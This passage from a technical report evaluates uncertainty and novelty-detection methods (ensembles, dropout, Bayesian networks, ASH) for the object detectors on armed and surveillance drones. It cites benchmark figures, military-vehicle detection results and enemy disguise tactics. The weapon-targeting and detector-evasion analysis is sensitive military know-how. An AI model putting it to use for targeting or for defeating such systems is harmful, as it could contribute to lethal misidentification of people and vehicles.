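| Ensemble of five | 0.921 | 360 | 5 |

DDU achieves two-thirds of the ensemble's improvement over softmax entropy, but it requires special training. For a designer who cannot retrain the network, the relevant comparison is between the ensemble and the first row, which differ by 90 misses per 1,000.

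On ImageNet, *probly* reports that deep ensembles clearly beat a single ResNet-50 at detecting far-OOD images. Evidential networks were among the worst methods, which is a reason to be cautious about choosing them to save computation. The single network did much better in a second test, which measured how well each method identifies the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. An ensemble may therefore help a drone more with unfamiliar inputs than with ordinary errors. However, a single network's baseline is easy to beat on far-OOD images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ReAct and ASH also easily beat softmax confidence on such images, with the same type of network and almost no added computation.

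The evidence for dropout is weaker. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) tested dropout with 30 passes on many classifiers. Dropout did better than softmax confidence, but its score was the entropy of the average prediction, so the comparison changed the score as well as adding dropout. Entropy calculated from a single ordinary pass gave most of the benefit. Using 30 dropout passes instead usually improved detection only slightly more, although a few networks gained or lost much more.

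In *Perturb and Correct*, Quint (2026) builds an ensemble from one trained network. The software randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then adjusts the next layer so that its output on familiar images stays almost the same. Repeating this produces networks that agree on familiar images but can disagree on others. On CIFAR-10, the method had an AUROC of 0.916 on near-OOD images and 0.951 on far-OOD images, better than an ordinary ensemble of five networks in the same tests.

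This saves training time and storage but much less time in flight, because each member must still run every layer from the first altered one onwards. LogitNorm, a training method that stops a network from becoming more confident merely by making all its logits larger, needs only a single pass and may do just as well. It scored 0.923 and 0.967 on CIFAR-10 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The ensemble's results come from a separate study, so the small difference between the two methods is not reliable.

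### Small training sets

Military developers may have only a few hundred pictures of some vehicles, and methods that need more computation have their clearest advantage when data is scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits. In a Bayesian network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The software drew 500 sets of weights from these distributions and averaged the outputs.

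They also compared two kinds of score, the entropy of the prediction and a nearest-neighbour score that rates an image as familiar if its logits are close to those of one class and far from those of the others. The table gives the average AUROC over four collections of clothing, letters and other characters.

| Training images | Entropy, one network | Entropy, 500 samples | Nearest neighbours, one network | Nearest neighbours, 500 samples |
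|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

One network with the nearest-neighbour score does almost as well as 500 samples with entropy, so a better score can provide most of the benefit that sampling appears to bring when only entropy is used. Part of the remaining difference may come from classification accuracy. With 500 training images, the Bayesian network classified 93% of digits correctly and the ordinary one 84%.

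The advantage shrank further when Raina and Schmah fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. With CIFAR-100 images as the novel ones, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.828 with a single network and 0.848 with 500 samples from a Bayesian network. At the threshold that caught 95% of novel images, the single network also flagged 57% of familiar ones, and the Bayesian network flagged 51%. Mutual information, the standard measure of disagreement between samples, had an AUROC of only 0.784.

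A drone developer with little data would probably start from such a pretrained network, which makes ordinary ensembles harder to build. *A critical synthesis of uncertainty quantification and foundation models* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2026) left full ensembles out of its tests because starting each member from random weights would destroy what the network had learned in pretraining. Engineers could instead start every member from the same pretrained weights, but the members would then be more alike.

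Landgraf and colleagues compared five ways of estimating the error in a network's distance predictions from single images, using indoor scenes, streets, household objects and aerial photographs. The most promising was a network that outputs a distance and a variance in one pass. It could give a drone useful error margins for range, but it learns how noisy or ambiguous familiar images are, so it is not designed to recognise a new type of vehicle.

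### Studies of object detectors

Three recent studies tested uncertainty methods on object detection, which is closer to targeting than image classification is. Their results seem to conflict on whether repeated passes through the network help.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection* (Mielke, 2025) favours ensembles over dropout. Mielke trained versions of YOLOv8 Nano and compared an ensemble of 20 networks with 20 passes of dropout on everyday photographs with increasing amounts of noise, blur, brightness change and pixelation. The ensemble's uncertainty was steadier and reflected more disagreement. Dropout came close only when it switched off at least 30% of the units in the detection head, the last part of the network. When dropout was applied in the layers just before the head, disagreement barely rose as the corruption increased.

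Neither method gave a strong warning in every condition. The uncertainty from dropout typically rose by only 5–10% as brightness corruption went from none to the most severe level. Under the heaviest noise, the network found about 1% of the objects, and the uncertainty measures became erratic. The objects it still found were larger on average, which Mielke describes as survivorship bias. A drone could therefore report modest uncertainty about the few vehicles it detects in bad conditions while it misses all the small ones.

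Müller and colleagues compared dropout with two related methods: DropBlock, which switches off patches of a layer's output, and stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks of the network at random. To test how well each method's uncertainty estimates identified mistakes, they discarded the most uncertain detections first and measured the accuracy of the rest. The score is the area under the resulting curve, with a maximum of 1. For YOLOv8x, it was 0.668 with dropout, 0.771 with DropBlock and 0.778 with stochastic depth. These scores are for each method's best compromise between accuracy and uncertainty. The confidence cut-offs differ between methods and strongly affect the scores.

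The networks were also tested on unusual images, such as scenes in bad weather, cartoons and tattoos. With dropout, the average precision of Faster R-CNN, an older and slower object detector, fell from 0.270 on ordinary photographs to 0.064 on tattoos, and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx also lost much of their accuracy, but their entropy hardly rose. One likely reason is that their score averages the uncertainty over all classes, most of which have a probability near zero for any object. A drone that runs a YOLO network may need a different score, such as the maximum logit.

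In the third study, netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), YOLO11 Nano was trained on street scenes in mostly clear weather and then tested on scenes with fog, rain or different cameras. The plain detector, with uncertainty scored as one minus its confidence, did better than an ensemble, dropout and an evidential method on all four measures of uncertainty, including AUROC and FPR95. It was also the fastest, running at about 21 frames a second on a server CPU, compared with 19 for the evidential method, 16 for the ensemble and less than 7 for dropout.

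The studies differ in what they repeated, what they compared and what they counted as success.

| Study | What runs repeatedly | Compared with | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mielke | the whole network | dropout against ensembles | uncertainty rises with corruption |
| Müller and colleagues | the whole network | three kinds of random passes | uncertain detections are more often wrong, and confidence matches accuracy |
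| netidee | the classification head | plain confidence | uncertainty separates right from wrong detections |

*Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches* (netidee, 2025) describes an earlier stage of the same project and reports that the project's "ensemble" was a sub-ensemble, whose heads can disagree less than Mielke's separate networks. At that stage, the project also scored the ensemble and dropout by entropy, which did much worse than confidence even on the plain detector, so the choice of score may explain part of the apparent failure of repeated passes. The project had also not yet tuned the more complex methods.

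The results are compatible. Full ensembles can respond to corruption better than dropout does, while an imitation of an ensemble that uses less compute can, with a poor score, do worse than plain confidence. Neither Mielke nor Müller and colleagues compared their methods with plain confidence from an unmodified detector, so their results do not show that the extra passes are worth the time. All three studies mainly tested familiar kinds of objects under difficult conditions, and none measured how often a detector flags a new type of vehicle.

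### How far civilian results carry over to military vehicles

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested object detectors trained on civilian images against a new military dataset. The dataset has 3,316 frames from 80 videos, recorded from drones and from the ground, and includes T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles and self-propelled howitzers. Snow, rain and trees partly hide some of the targets. The study merged all vehicles into one class, so a detector only had to draw a box around each vehicle, without naming its type.

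YOLOv8x had an average precision of only 14% on military images, whereas a version with dropout reached 50% on everyday photographs in Müller and colleagues' tests. The image collections and classes differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Part of the drop also has little practical importance, because the networks sometimes left a tank's gun barrel outside the bounding box, which lowered the score even though they had found the tank.

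Small objects, defined as those with an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels, were by far the hardest to detect. The best average precision was 8% on small objects and 59% on large ones.

Extra training on civilian drone footage improved accuracy only on aerial images. With a looser standard for box placement, it raised the accuracy of the large version of YOLOv8 from 13% to 18% on aerial images but lowered it from 23% to 15% on images from the ground. Location may explain part of the difference between the two viewpoints, because all the aerial videos were from France and all the ground videos were from Norway. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still essential. The developers of the Swedish strike drone retrain their network on data from the field, so its accuracy on its intended targets could be much higher than these figures.

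The study did not test novelty detection, but its results affect how much a better novelty detector can achieve. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar launchers appear and the object detector draws boxes around 400 of them. At the miss rates estimated for CIFAR-10, DDU would let 156 of those 400 pass as known vehicles and an ensemble would let 144 pass. The ensemble would therefore catch 12 more launchers than DDU, compared with 30 more if all 1,000 had boxes, because neither method can score a launcher without a box. The 600 launchers without boxes are a problem for surveillance, and a strike drone might attack the 144 to 156 with wrong labels by mistake.

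Larger networks generally did better on the military images, so a designer with spare computing time has to consider whether a larger object detector would be more useful than extra passes for novelty detection.

Results from photographs are even weaker evidence of how well detectors work on radar and infrared images, which have different textures and noise. Designers would have to rank the detectors again for each sensor.

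### Whether extra computation buys safety

Ensembles of complete networks have fairly consistently beaten a single network's ordinary score, in Mukhoti and colleagues' near-OOD test, in *probly*'s far-OOD test and, by smaller margins on most tasks, on microcontrollers. A designer with no examples of novelty to test with might reasonably accept the extra computation for that consistency, since a score that needs little computation, such as ASH, can be excellent on one network and poor on another.

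More computation does not always improve detection. ODIN, multi-layer Mahalanobis distance and DUO all require much more computation than softmax confidence but did worse in the near-OOD comparisons above. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ordinary ensembles with ones whose members are themselves Bayesian networks. The Bayesian ensembles detected novel inputs better, but those with 10 or 20 members made worse predictions on familiar data than ordinary ensembles did. The best way to build the members depended on the dataset and the network.

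Zhang and colleagues report that no method wins consistently. The trade-off between computation and reliability can still matter for a drone, because it carries one network and faces one set of conditions, and methods can differ greatly within a single setting. On ImageNet's far-OOD images, softmax confidence misses an estimated 570 per 1,000, while ASH misses an estimated 220. The changing ranking is a reason to test several scores on the drone's own network and images, which takes engineering time on the ground but no computation in flight.

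Better training can also improve detection without slowing the drone. AugMix, which trains a network on blends of altered copies of each photograph, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822. That corresponds to about 80 fewer misses per 1,000, similar to the gain from replacing softmax entropy with an ensemble on CIFAR-10. AugMix also raised the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. LogitNorm is less dependable. On ImageNet, it improved far-OOD detection but made near-OOD detection slightly worse.

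Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain about a separate set of images that belong to none of its classes. On CIFAR-10 it raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.880 to 0.948, cutting the estimated misses from 490 to 260 per 1,000. Part of this gain may arise because the training outliers and one of the near-OOD test sets both come from ImageNet, although their categories do not overlap. With 200 ImageNet classes, near-OOD AUROC rose by only 0.015 and far-OOD detection got slightly worse. Designers of an armed drone could use pictures of other vehicles as outliers, but the benefit would depend on how closely those vehicles resembled the ones the drone later encountered.

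### Conditions that benchmarks do not test

Benchmarks use separate photographs, while a drone's camera records many nearly identical frames of the same object. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 novel inputs could be 33 seconds of video of one launcher. A detector that misses 40% of novel frames might miss 40% of the frames of each launcher, in which case pooling several frames would catch nearly every launcher. It might instead miss every frame of 40% of the launchers, and then pooling would not help. An AUROC calculated from separate photographs cannot distinguish these cases.

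Similar frames also make test results look more precise than they are. A measured rate of 50% would have an error margin of about 2 percentage points if the 3,316 frames in Liezenga and colleagues' collection were independent, but about 11 points if each of the 80 videos effectively counts as one observation. The larger margin exceeds many of the differences between detectors. Designers should therefore count vehicles and flights as well as frames.

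The standard tests also treat corrupted images separately. Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum detection test adds blurred, noisy and restyled pictures of familiar objects to the familiar set, so a detector has to accept them and still flag novel objects. All the methods they tested performed much worse on it. This test is closer to a drone's task, because a drone has to accept a known truck in fog and flag an unknown launcher in the same fog.

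For the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also tune the detectors on a small set of novel images from categories that are not in the final test, but a weapon's designers may have no such examples. Results on ImageNet also depend on how the researchers grouped the novel images. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that the researchers had no clear way to decide by content which images were near-OOD, so they sorted the collections by their difficulty for existing detectors.

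*OODD* (2025) describes a detector that learns during operation by updating a dictionary of features as it processes new images. On CIFAR-100 it reached a far-OOD AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.824 for nearest neighbours, which would cut the estimated misses from 630 to 300 per 1,000. The gain may be smaller on a drone, because a benchmark supplies thousands of novel images, while a drone on a short flight might meet only one unfamiliar vehicle and have little chance to learn from it.

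Average results are even less useful against an enemy, who can choose which inputs the drone receives. In *RankOOD*, softmax confidence has an error rate of 66% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD collection, and 26% on the wildlife photographs. A benchmark averages over such differences, but an enemy who could test disguises on a captured drone would use the one that worked best. If ten disguises had miss rates spread evenly from 5% to 95%, the average would be 50%, but the drone would miss the enemy's chosen disguise 95% of the time. The unencrypted modules from the Zaporizhzhia attack show that capturing a drone can expose its software.

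Disguises such as netting or painted panels might also make ordinary trucks look novel, triggering so many flags that operators raise the threshold or ignore the warnings. Running more networks would not necessarily prevent either tactic, since networks trained on the same pictures may rely on the same features. Designers would have to test the whole system, including its threshold and its response to a flag, against people trying to fool it.
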